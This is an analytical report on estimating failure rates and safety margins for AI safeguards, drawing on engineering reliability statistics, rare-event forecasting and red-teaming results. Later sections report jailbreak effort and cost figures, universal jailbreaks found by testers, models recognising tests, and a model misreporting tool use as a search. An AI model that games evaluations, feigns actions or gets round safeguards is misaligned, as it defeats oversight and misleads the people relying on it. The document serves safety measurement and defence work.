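The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992. According to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the weapons laboratories began developing a new way to assess them in 2001. The method, called quantification of margins and uncertainties, combines computer simulations, old test results, smaller experiments and expert judgement.

Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005), in *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, explain the idea with a petrol engine. A spark needs a certain minimum energy to ignite the fuel. Below that minimum the engine fails, and well above it extra energy makes almost no difference. The engineer wants to know how far the normal spark energy is above this "cliff", and whether that distance is larger than the possible error in the estimates.

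Suppose the best estimates are 50 units for the spark's energy and 30 for the minimum needed to start the engine. The margin, M, is 20. If the spark could be 8 units weaker than estimated and the minimum could be 4 units higher, the total uncertainty, U, is 12. The ratio M/U is 20/12, or about 1.7. A ratio above 1 means the engine should still start if both estimates are wrong by the full amount.

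This ratio is easy to misread because it depends on how the margin and U are defined. Eardley and colleagues subtract the uncertainty when they calculate the margin, which reduces the margin in this example to 8 and the ratio to 0.7. The definition of U matters even more. If U is the largest possible error, a ratio just above 1 is enough. If U is one standard deviation of a normal distribution, the ratio has to be about 3 for a failure chance near 0.1%. If large errors are more common than in a normal distribution, the ratio may have to be much higher.

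The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed the method for Congress. Their report, *Use of the QMU Methodology*, called it "a sound and valuable framework" but made serious criticisms. The laboratories had not agreed whether U meant one standard deviation or two. They treated U as a firm limit on the error, though it was hard to show that the error could not be larger. Their simulations modelled some physical processes crudely and omitted others, perhaps including some that nobody had recognised. They had also not finished identifying the points at which a weapon could fail. The report concluded that the method would depend on expert judgement for the foreseeable future, and that no ratio could replace that judgement.

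These criticisms weaken M/U as a measure of how safe something is. The ratio is more useful for tracking one system over time, which the committee considered its most effective use. If a component's ratio falls every year, engineers know to replace it even if they disagree about exactly what a ratio of 1.7 means.

The committee also distinguished two situations in which a device has a 90% chance of working. In one, manufacturing varies and one device in ten fails. In the other, the devices are practically identical, and there is a 10% chance that the designers have misunderstood the physics and every device will fail. Using two devices raises the chance that at least one works to 99% in the first case, but leaves it at 90% in the second.

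Because the method relies on experts, Eardley and colleagues suggested checking the experts' record. From informal conversations, they estimated that about 24 of the nearly 1,200 US nuclear tests had given results the experts didn't expect, an error rate of about 2%. They contrasted this kind of count with NASA's earlier claim that the Space Shuttle had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fatal crash, which two crashes had disproved.

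### The conditions for calculating a margin

To different degrees, these methods depend on four conditions:

- Engineers have measured how load and capacity vary.
- The physics or technology stays the same between measurement and use.
- There is a record of past failures.
- The load does not adapt to the design.

An AI service meets them much better for ordinary traffic than for deliberate misuse.

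A company that handles 10 million requests a day can measure its false positives, its computing load and the number of alerts its reviewers receive. It could use the reliability index to decide how many reviewers to hire. If reviewers can clear an average of 150 alerts an hour and an average of 100 arrive, with standard deviations of 15 and 10, the first row of the table above applies and they will fall behind in about 0.3% of hours. This estimate holds only for the usual mix of traffic. The company has much less data on misses, or on the rate at which they fall as it spends more on safeguards, and that rate is the equivalent of van Dantzig's α.

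AI systems mostly lack stability because companies change them often. Anthropic changed Fable's classifiers at least twice in the two months after launch. A trained model and its classifier don't wear out, and a company can repeat a test on exactly the same version, which a bridge builder can't do, but the results apply only to that version. Foundation engineers also meet conditions they couldn't measure beforehand, and some adjust the design as they build, which the American engineer Ralph Peck called the observational method.

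Companies have records of minor failures, including jailbreaks that users and paid testers have reported. With enough of these, a company could develop a customary margin for mild harms, or put a price on each miss as van Dantzig did for floods. There is no comparable series of disasters caused with the help of AI, so for the worst cases a company has neither a target for β based on accepted practice nor a well-founded V.

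The failures it does record may also be linked. All of a service's customers use copies of the same model behind the same classifiers, so a universal jailbreak that works on one copy will probably work on all. This is closer to the Academies' example of identical devices than to their example in which a tenth fail, and adding another copy of the same classifier would not help.

The fourth condition fails whenever someone is trying to defeat the safeguard. Where a storm hits a dike doesn't depend on where the dike is lowest, but attackers search for a classifier's weak points and share what they find. If a company calculates β from last month's attacks, the result may no longer hold once attackers change their methods in response.

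## How low a failure rate can testing establish before launch?

Many AI service failures involve no attacker, such as when a coding assistant deletes the wrong file or a chatbot gives the wrong dose for a medicine. Nobody is adapting to the safeguards in these cases, so a company can treat a test as a sample of what will happen after launch. If the test resembles real use, the company can use statistics to calculate how low a failure rate the results establish.

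### The rule of three

Suppose a company runs n independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still give a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a service completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 clean trials, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, meaning that a service with a higher rate would pass such a test less than 5% of the time. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and if two fail, to about 6.3/n.

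Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. A service with 10 million requests a day would still fail ten times a day at that rate. To show that the service fails less than once a day, the company would need 30 million trials without a failure.

Smaller tests leave room for much higher failure rates. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites an evaluation that found no cases of one kind of misconduct by an OpenAI model in 2,800 trials. By the rule of three, the rate could still be as high as 0.11%, or about 1,100 failures per million uses.

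A company also needs a safety margin to pass a test like this. If its true failure rate equals the limit, it has only a 5% chance of seeing no failures. At half the limit the chance is 22%, and at a tenth it is 74%. To have a 95% chance of passing, the true rate has to be about 1/58 of the limit. A longer test reduces the margin needed. For a limit of one in a million, a test of 17 million trials that tolerates up to ten failures gives the same confidence as 3 million trials with none. A service with a true rate of a third of the limit would pass the longer test 97% of the time, but the shorter one only 37% of the time.

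Whether a company can afford millions of trials depends mostly on how the results are checked. Three million trials cost $30,000 if software can run and check each one for a cent, but $30 million if an expert has to read each answer for $10.

### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Computer scientists studied these limits for aircraft software in the early 1990s. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini recall that some safety-critical systems had to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340 years of testing on 1,000 computers. They had warned in their original paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), that such requirements often lay at or beyond the limits of the state of the art.

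A short calculation shows how little a clean record promises. Suppose an engineer considers every failure rate equally likely beforehand, and the software then runs for t hours without failing. The chance that it runs for another s hours without failing is

t / (t + s).

A year without a failure therefore gives only a 50% chance of another year without one. An engineer with other evidence, such as a mathematical proof that part of the program is correct, can reasonably expect better odds.

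*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers two ways to avoid so much testing and rejects both. One is to extrapolate from the way failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, but this still requires too much testing. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, in the hope that the versions will rarely fail together. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 hours, independently, they fail together once in 100 million hours. But if 1% of each version's failures also affect the other, they fail together once in a million hours, which is 100 times as often. Ruling out that overlap takes about as much testing as the separate versions were meant to save. An AI company has the same problem if it estimates how often two filters will both miss something by multiplying their miss rates, without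 testing them together.

Driverless cars need less extreme reliability, but testing them is slower. In *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND calculated that a company would need 275 million miles of driving without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars kill no more than 1.09 people per 100 million miles, the rate for human drivers in America. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take more than 12 years to cover that distance.

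The robotaxi company Waymo has now driven almost that far. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that over 271 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, Waymo's cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Waymo puts the reduction at 82% (*Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, Slashdot, 2026), so the two figures imply about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,025. An independent study of roughly 50 million of Waymo's miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers (*Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, TechSpot, 2026).

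The 271 million miles provide plenty of evidence about injuries but very little about deaths. At the death rate RAND used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would barely show that the self-driving cars were no worse.

Waymo gathered this evidence by carrying passengers after launch, and its software changed during that time. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post, Strigini (2025) defended RAND's conclusion but noted that the calculation assumes the car and the way people use it stay the same. An AI company can run trials much faster than a car company, but it also changes its product more often.

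### Choosing a cut-off with a guarantee

A company can also use the arithmetic behind the rule of three to set a classifier's cut-off. Suppose it collects n harmful requests at random from the kind its service will receive and sets the cut-off at their lowest score, so that the classifier blocks them all. Call s the score that 1% of all harmful requests fall below. The cut-off will miss more than 1% of harmful requests only if it is higher than s, which requires all n examples to score above s. The chance of that is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299.

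With 299 harmful examples, the company can be 95% confident that the classifier misses at most 1% of harmful requests. To lower that limit to 0.01% with the same confidence, it needs about 30,000. The guarantee holds however bad the classifier is, but a bad classifier will give some harmful examples very low scores, so the company will have to block many more harmless requests to catch them.

With more examples, the company can let a few through and still keep its promise. For a safety limit of 1% and 95% confidence, the figures are:

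| Harmful examples | Misses allowed in the test | Measured miss rate | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0% | 1 point |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.40% | 0.60 points |
| 10,000 | 83 | 0.83% | 0.17 points |
| 100,000 | about 950 | 0.95% | 0.05 points |

A company can calculate this margin before launch. It accounts only for random variation in which examples are sampled. With large samples, quadrupling the number of examples roughly halves the margin.

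More test data can also save money. The first invented service had a safety limit of 2% and paid ten cents for each false positive. With 500 harmful examples, it could accept a measured miss rate of up to 0.8%. The loosest cut-off in its table that met this limit was 50, which cost $5,000 a day. With 10,000 examples, it could accept up to 1.76% and use a cut-off of 70, which cost $1,800 a day. If the extra 9,500 examples cost $10 each, the savings would cover their cost in about a month.

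Statisticians call this general approach Neyman–Pearson classification: keep the more serious error below a limit with high probability, then make the other error as rare as possible. Conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, needs fewer examples because it makes a weaker promise. For misses, it picks the loosest cut-off that satisfies

(misses in the test + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit.

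Testing 99 examples with no misses is enough to meet a 1% limit on the miss rate. But the method controls only the average miss rate over many repetitions of the whole procedure. The chance that a particular launch has a miss rate above 1% is 0.99⁹⁹, or 37%. That risk may be acceptable to a company setting hundreds of cut-offs for mild harms, but not to one setting a single cut-off for biological weapons.

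Random examples of the worst requests are also hard to get. If 1,000 harmful requests of all kinds arrive each day, collecting 30,000 would take a month, and staff would have to recognise every one. Experts can write more, but invented requests are not a random sample of real ones, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to tests that use them.

### Correcting for many attempts

A company that tests several settings may approve an unsafe one by luck. In the earlier example of five unsafe configurations, the chance was 83%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted chance of error among the settings. If the total is 5% and there are five settings, each gets 1%. The number of clean examples needed for a 1% miss rate then rises from 299 to 459. With 100 settings it rises to only 757, so the correction requires little extra testing compared with the risk it removes.

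Learn then Test, which Angelopoulos and another group of colleagues published in 2021, applies this idea to combinations of settings, such as the two cut-offs in a two-stage filter. For each combination, the company tests the hypothesis that its failure rate is above the limit. It keeps only the combinations for which it can reject that hypothesis after the correction, then chooses the cheapest of them.

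If the company can put the settings in order before it sees any results, it may not need to correct for testing several of them. It starts with the strictest setting, tests each one at the full 5% level and stops at the first that fails. It can approve an unsafe setting only if the first unsafe one in the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The company can therefore choose among all possible positions of a single cut-off without correcting for the number of positions.

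With any of these methods, a company that retrains the classifier on the examples that got through needs fresh examples to test it again.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A test with no failures can still show how close the model came to failing. An AI model's answers vary, so the same request might produce a harmless answer 9,999 times and a harmful one once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a request produces a given behaviour the request's elicitation probability. They measured it for each test request, sometimes by repeating the request but usually by calculating how likely the model was to write one specific answer. They then used the highest values to forecast the highest elicitation probability among the requests in a much larger deployment.

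The forecast converts each probability p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for record floods, suggests that the share S of requests scoring above ψ will often follow a straight line at high scores:

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

The researchers fitted a and b to the ten highest scores and extended the line. On that line, each tenfold increase in requests multiplies −ln p by the same factor, where p is the worst request's probability of failure. If the worst of 100 requests fails with probability 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴, the exponent halves with each tenfold increase, so the forecast for the worst of 10,000 is 10⁻².

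| Number of requests | Chance that the worst one produces a failure |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 32% |

A company that ran each of 1,000 test requests once would almost certainly see no failures, but the forecast would still show a risk of failures in the larger deployment.

Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance, without adapting them to the answers. The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000, and 72% were within a factor of ten of the actual result. Of the forecasts that used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted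 a bell curve to all the scores.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Many of the large errors were in the probability of one exact sentence, which is often so small that being wrong by a factor of 1,000 makes no practical difference. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled actual answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. The average error there was only a factor of 1.5, and 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

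The study also covered failures that users don't intend. The researchers generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as telling the model to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions that offered a chance to seek power or avoid being switched off. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error was 14 points when no instructions in the test had pushed that probability above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

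Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and they drew the test and deployment requests from the same source. A follow-up with real users' requests, Schwarzer and Niekum's *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), had worse results. They used prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations and forecast the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried.

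They attribute this to rare kinds of request that were in the deployment but not in the test. If one prompt in 100 million is especially dangerous, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment of 10 billion will contain about 100. A line fitted to the ordinary prompts can't be used to forecast failures on the dangerous kind. Schwarzer and Niekum responded by retraining models so that their worst scores followed the line more closely. On the toxic prompts, a version of this retraining designed to change the model as little as possible cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2. This may help, but they acknowledge that a model trained to lower a risk score can do so without becoming safer.

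### Making rare failures easier to count

Another approach makes failures common on purpose and then corrects for having done so. In importance sampling, a researcher builds a less safe version of the model, collects its failures and gives each one a weight:

weight = (original model's probability of that answer) / (unsafe model's probability of it).

Suppose the unsafe version fails 10% of the time, and the original is 1,000 times less likely to give each failing answer. In 500 trials of the unsafe version, the researcher sees about 50 failures and gives each a weight of 0.001. The original's estimated failure rate is then 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. Testing the original directly 500 times would probably have found no failures.

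Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared this approach with extrapolation in very small models. They tried to estimate the chance that a random input would produce a particular word or piece of a word, where that chance was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method was limited to about 65,000 runs of the model, and the researchers used 4.3 billion runs to find the right answers. Importance sampling, which here meant searching for inputs that produced the output, beat extrapolation from the model's internal numbers, and both beat direct sampling. But importance sampling only works if the search finds such inputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) traces a weakness of the extrapolation method to treating parts of the model's internal state as independent when they are only uncorrelated.

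*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied importance sampling to larger models and whole answers. When asked 313 harmful questions once each, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them, but after 10,000 tries per question it had given at least one harmful answer to 74%. Importance sampling matched direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require building an unsafe version of the model. It samples from the original model and repeatedly shifts effort towards unfinished answers that seem likely to end in failure.

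Reichherzer and colleagues studied a coding failure that no user would request, in which a model compares secret codes in a way that leaks information through timing. They trained a model to avoid it. A test of 2,000 trials typically found no failures in either the original or the retrained model, so it couldn't show whether the training had helped. Answering that by direct counting took a few hundred thousand trials. Their shortcut reverses the effect of the training and continues in that direction until failures are common, then extrapolates back to estimate the lower failure rates. With about 1,000 checked answers for each measurement, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the direct count, for failure rates as low as a few in 100,000.

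A company could allow for an error of that size by requiring the estimated failure rate to be no more than a third of its safety limit, or a tenth to be more careful. On realistic coding tasks, though, one estimate was about eight times too low, and importance sampling sometimes gave estimates more than 50 times too low because the unsafe version rarely made the same mistakes as the original. The evidence comes from one fairly small model writing short pieces of code.

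### Replaying real conversations

Developers with an existing product can build a more realistic test from its traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and had a new OpenAI model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers ran the same checks on real traffic. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

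The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A fivefold safety margin would have covered most of the errors but not that one.

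Assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model did nearly as well as the simulation, which was more accurate for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The simulation was more useful when rates changed substantially, which is when a company most needs a warning. It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 rates that rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real systems, such as how the model's tools behaved, rather than from changes in what users asked. OpenAI can fix some of those differences, but the limited sample size is harder to fix. Williams and colleagues point out that a disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of a million.

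### When extra margin helps

A margin can cover a change in the mix of requests if the company can limit the size of the change. If no kind of request becomes more than three times as common as it was in the test, the overall failure rate can at most triple. A company with a 1% limit could therefore test to 0.33%, which takes about 900 examples without a failure instead of 299. But if the test left out a kind of request that appears later, multiplying the test result can't account for it. When Schwarzer and Niekum tested a model only on the mildest attempts to extract a password and then used stronger ones, the squared forecast error more than quadrupled. They also proved that two sources of requests can look almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ enormously in their worst cases.

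Even rewording a question can change how often a model gives a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues used one model to paraphrase a harmful question 25 times, and the estimated chance of a harmful answer from another model rose from about one in a million to 19% for the worst version. A company that tests only one wording of each question may need a margin of several orders of magnitude, so it would do better to test many wordings.

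**Wrong labels.** Suppose the people or software judging a test notice only a random 80% of failures. The company can correct for this by dividing its upper bound on the failure rate by 0.8. The correction fails if the judge and the classifier miss the same kinds of request. If neither recognises 5% of harmful requests, those requests never enter the test set, and the true miss rate is at least 5% even if the test finds no misses. Experts who review a random sample of unflagged traffic might find some of these requests, but they would have to read a lot of traffic.

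Correlated failures weaken the evidence from a test. Suppose a company writes ten versions of each of 30 harmful prompts. If all ten versions of a prompt always pass or fail together, the company has only 30 independent examples, not 300. Passing all 300 then shows that the miss rate is below about 10%, not 1%. The company can correct for this by counting prompts instead of versions, as long as it knows which examples are related. Correlation also affects what happens after launch. An average of ten failures a day could mean ten every day, or none for months and then thousands in an afternoon because a popular app sends the same faulty request. A safety margin on the average rate doesn't protect against such a burst.

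**Models that recognise tests.** In the study by Williams and colleagues, a detector built from GPT-5.2 classified 98.9% to 100% of that model's transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The model's own reasoning mentioned being tested much less often, and a model that recognises a test may still behave normally. But if a model behaves well only when it thinks someone is testing it, a million more recognisable trials would reduce the statistical error without showing how it behaves in real use, and a safety margin calculated from those trials would not help. A more realistic test might help. In the study's replayed conversations, all three measures of test recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of their levels in real traffic.

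## Can a margin be calculated against people trying to defeat it?

The statistical methods above treat a test as a sample of later use, but attackers don't send a random sample of requests. They look for the rare one that works, use it again and may share it. A company can still use engineering terms, with capacity as the effort needed to defeat a safeguard, in hours or dollars, and load as the effort attackers will put in. Red-teaming provides evidence about capacity. There is much less evidence about load, because people who would try to build a weapon rarely disclose how long they would spend on it.

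### Anthropic's red-teaming

Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report cites two large exercises. In the first, the company invited 405 people to extract answers to ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000. The 183 active participants spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours over two months without finding a universal jailbreak. Success required getting all ten answers with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. When Sharma and colleagues raised the requirement to a level of detail similar to the unguarded model's, nobody got more than six answers.

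The figure of 3,000 hours is cautious, since the researchers' central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They estimated the time from usage logs, which they calibrated against participants' own reports. They excluded one report that seemed to answer all ten questions, because a fault in the surrounding software let some text through after the classifier flagged it. That exclusion is fair in a study of classifiers, but an attacker could exploit either kind of failure.

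The second exercise was the February 2025 public challenge mentioned earlier. Four of the 339 people who passed the first question answered all eight, taking 50 hours on average. According to Anthropic, nobody finished in the first five days, and all four finished in the last two. Anthropic judged only one of the four jailbreaks universal and called another borderline. Participants spent about 3,700 hours in total attacking classifiers that were larger and stricter than the ones Anthropic later deployed.

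### What the hours allow

The rule of three applies to hours as well as trials. If attackers discover universal jailbreaks at a constant rate, 3,000 hours without a discovery give a 95% upper bound of one per 1,000 hours. Finding no universal jailbreaks in the invited study is therefore compatible with ten discoveries in 10,000 hours of attack, or about six using the central estimate of 4,720 hours.

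A popular service could easily face 10,000 hours of attack if 1,000 people spent ten hours each. One universal jailbreak may be enough to cause trouble if its discoverer publishes it. To be 95% confident that 10,000 hours of attack had at most a 10% chance of producing one, a company would need about 284,000 hours of red-teaming without a success. At $50 an hour, that would cost about $14 million, and the result would apply only to the version tested.

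The same arithmetic gives these rates for Anthropic's exercises:

| Exercise | Hours | Successes | Successes per 10,000 hours | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited study | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Public challenge, all eight questions answered | 3,700 | 4 | 11 | 25 |
| Public challenge, truly universal jailbreaks | 3,700 | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Production system of January 2026 | 1,736 | 0 | 0 | 17 |

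The system in the last row is the cheapest that Cunningham and colleagues tested, and they consider it the most robust. Its upper bound is worse than the invited study's only because testers spent fewer hours on it.

Testers found one serious but not universal weakness in that system in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation. The rate per attempt is nearly four times lower, but if the two systems were equally easy to break and the attempts were independent, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur about 15% of the time. The new system is probably stronger, but a single discovery is too little evidence to say by how much.

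### Why 50 hours is a poor measure of capacity

The 50-hour average from the public challenge counts only the people who succeeded, who spent about 200 of the 3,700 hours. Counting everyone's time, there was one success for every 925 hours. This affects the incentive to report jailbreaks. Anthropic pays up to $26,000 for one, which it calculates as $520 an hour if the work takes 50 hours. A red-teamer who doesn't know in advance whether they will succeed should expect much less, about $28 an hour at the challenge's success rate.

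The seven-day limit also lowered the average, because nobody working alone could have recorded a success that took more than the 168 hours in a week.

Dividing total hours by successes assumes that every hour of attack is equally dangerous, which is probably wrong. If 339 people shared the 3,700 hours, they averaged about 11 hours each, yet nobody finished in under 33. If the success rate were constant, some successes should have come in people's early hours, when most of the effort took place. Attackers probably have to learn how a safeguard behaves before they can defeat it, so one person who persists for 50 hours is more dangerous than 50 people who try for an hour each. Active participants in the invited study averaged only 16 to 26 hours, depending on which estimate of the total is right. Some will have spent far longer, but the 3,000 hours may include fairly few long attempts.

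If attackers share what they find, a safeguard lasts only until the fastest of them defeats it, so even a perfectly measured average would overstate the margin. Suppose 99 attackers would each need 500 hours and one would need 30. The average is about 495 hours, but the safeguard would fail after 30.

Two features of the challenge made the attackers' job easier than in reality. Participants could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was good enough, and for the sixth question every successful participant needed at least 40 rounds of its feedback. A real attacker would often have to follow an answer's instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In a live service, Anthropic can retrain a classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in an hour or two, although deploying it sometimes takes days.

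### Jailbreaks that damage the model

A jailbreak can succeed and still give an attacker little help. Anthropic tested this with 24 people who had scientific backgrounds but no biology experience. It divided them into three groups of eight and asked them to plan how to obtain a dangerous virus. One group had only the internet, one had an unguarded model, and one had a guarded model plus a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, and the unguarded-model group did significantly better than both. A trial this small could have missed a modest benefit from the jailbreak.

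Cunningham and colleagues found that one attack cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. They noted that this wide variation was a concern because attackers could probably find methods that lowered the score less.

Later evidence suggests they were right to worry. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the institute's testers used universal jailbreaks to get answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) examined 28 jailbreaks, most of them by experienced red-teamers, and found that the jailbroken models kept their capabilities. A company that counts on jailbreaks to make its model less capable is relying on a margin that attackers can remove.

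### How the effort has changed

The Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but some systems took much longer to break than others. In two tests six months apart, its experts needed 10 minutes to defeat one leading system's biology safeguards and more than seven hours to defeat another's. The strength of a safeguard depended mainly on how much work the company had put into it, and hardly at all on how capable the model was. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, one of the Institute's researchers said that some companies' latest models took about 30 minutes to break and other companies' took about five hours.

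In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, the Institute jailbroke OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April. Within hours it also had a jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 that worked in single exchanges, and within days it had extended this to longer tasks. These times come from different systems and subjects, so they don't establish a trend, but they suggest that a skilled team can still jailbreak even the best systems with a few days' work, despite stronger safeguards.

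In Anthropic's tests, the result depended on who was attacking. Participants in its bounty programme made 569,000 attempts on an earlier two-stage system without finding a universal jailbreak. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. A margin calculated from the bounty results would have been correct for the participants but would have overstated the system's protection against those experts.

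Automation also makes hours of work a poor unit for measuring the margin. Suppose a universal jailbreak takes 900 hours of skilled work at $50 an hour, or $45,000. If no attacker will spend more than $15,000, the safety factor is 3. If software can do the same search for $4,500, the safety factor falls to 0.3, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, measures capacity as the dollars an attacker using FAR.AI's automated toolkit would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find a universal jailbreak, one that worked in every subject tested. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one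 with its toolkit would cost more than $14,000.

FAR.AI calls these figures optimistic because they assume an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, expert guidance increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. Newer models aren't always harder to jailbreak. The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists ten biology jailbreaks found with expert guidance in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but the newer model did about as badly or worse in the other four subjects.

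### From hours to expected harm

A company that knows a safeguard takes $14,000 or 50 hours to defeat still doesn't know whether that is enough. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose a way to find out in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, for a hypothetical developer whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm. They define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

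The developer first chooses a safety limit, such as a number of expected deaths or dollars of damage a year. Experts then write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to know, and red-teamers try to get them answered. Each red-teamer's results give a curve of requests answered against hours spent. The developer doesn't ban red-teamers' accounts, since that would interrupt the test. Instead, a separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban, and the developer adds that time to the curves.

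An "uplift model" turns the hours into harm. Write a for the number of attempts a year, D for the damage from a successful one, f(t) for the share of attackers who will spend t hours, and p(t) for the chance that t hours is enough. The expected harm is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where the integral is the average chance of success over all attackers. The developer calculates R with the guarded assistant and again with no assistant. The difference is the uplift, the harm that the assistant adds, and the developer launches only if it is below the limit.

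The red-team results change p(t), the attacker's chance of success after t hours of work. In the model, a safeguard makes each request take longer but doesn't make any request impossible. An attacker who spends 200 hours getting past the safeguards and 100 hours working with the assistant has the same chance of success as one who spends 100 hours with an unguarded assistant.

Here is an invented example in which safeguards triple the time needed in this way.

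| Hours an attacker will spend | Share of attackers | Success with no assistant | Success with unguarded assistant | Success with guarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 300 | 25% | 0.05% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 900 | 5% | 0.5% | 5% | 1% |

With 100 attempts a year and $1 billion of damage from each success, the expected harm is $37.5 million a year with no assistant, $570 million with an unguarded one and $75 million with a guarded one. The guarded assistant adds $37.5 million a year. If the safety limit on added harm is $50 million a year, the margin is $12.5 million.

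### How sensitive the answer is

Only one of the model's seven inputs comes from red-teaming. The last column shows how the example's $37.5 million changes if the developer has misjudged that input alone.

| Input | Where it comes from | Change | Uplift a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | Experts' judgement | Doubled | $75 million |
| Damage per success | Experts' judgement | Doubled | $75 million |
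| Time attackers will spend | Experts' judgement | 10% will spend 900 hours instead of 5%, and 65% will spend 100 instead of 70% | $62.5 million |
| Success with no assistant | Experts' judgement | Halved | $56 million |
| Success with unguarded assistant | Experts, using tests of the model's dangerous abilities | Doubled | $113 million |
| Requests an attacker makes per day of work | Experts, using the same tests | Halved | $113 million |
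| Time to get past safeguards | Red-teaming | Halved | $113 million |

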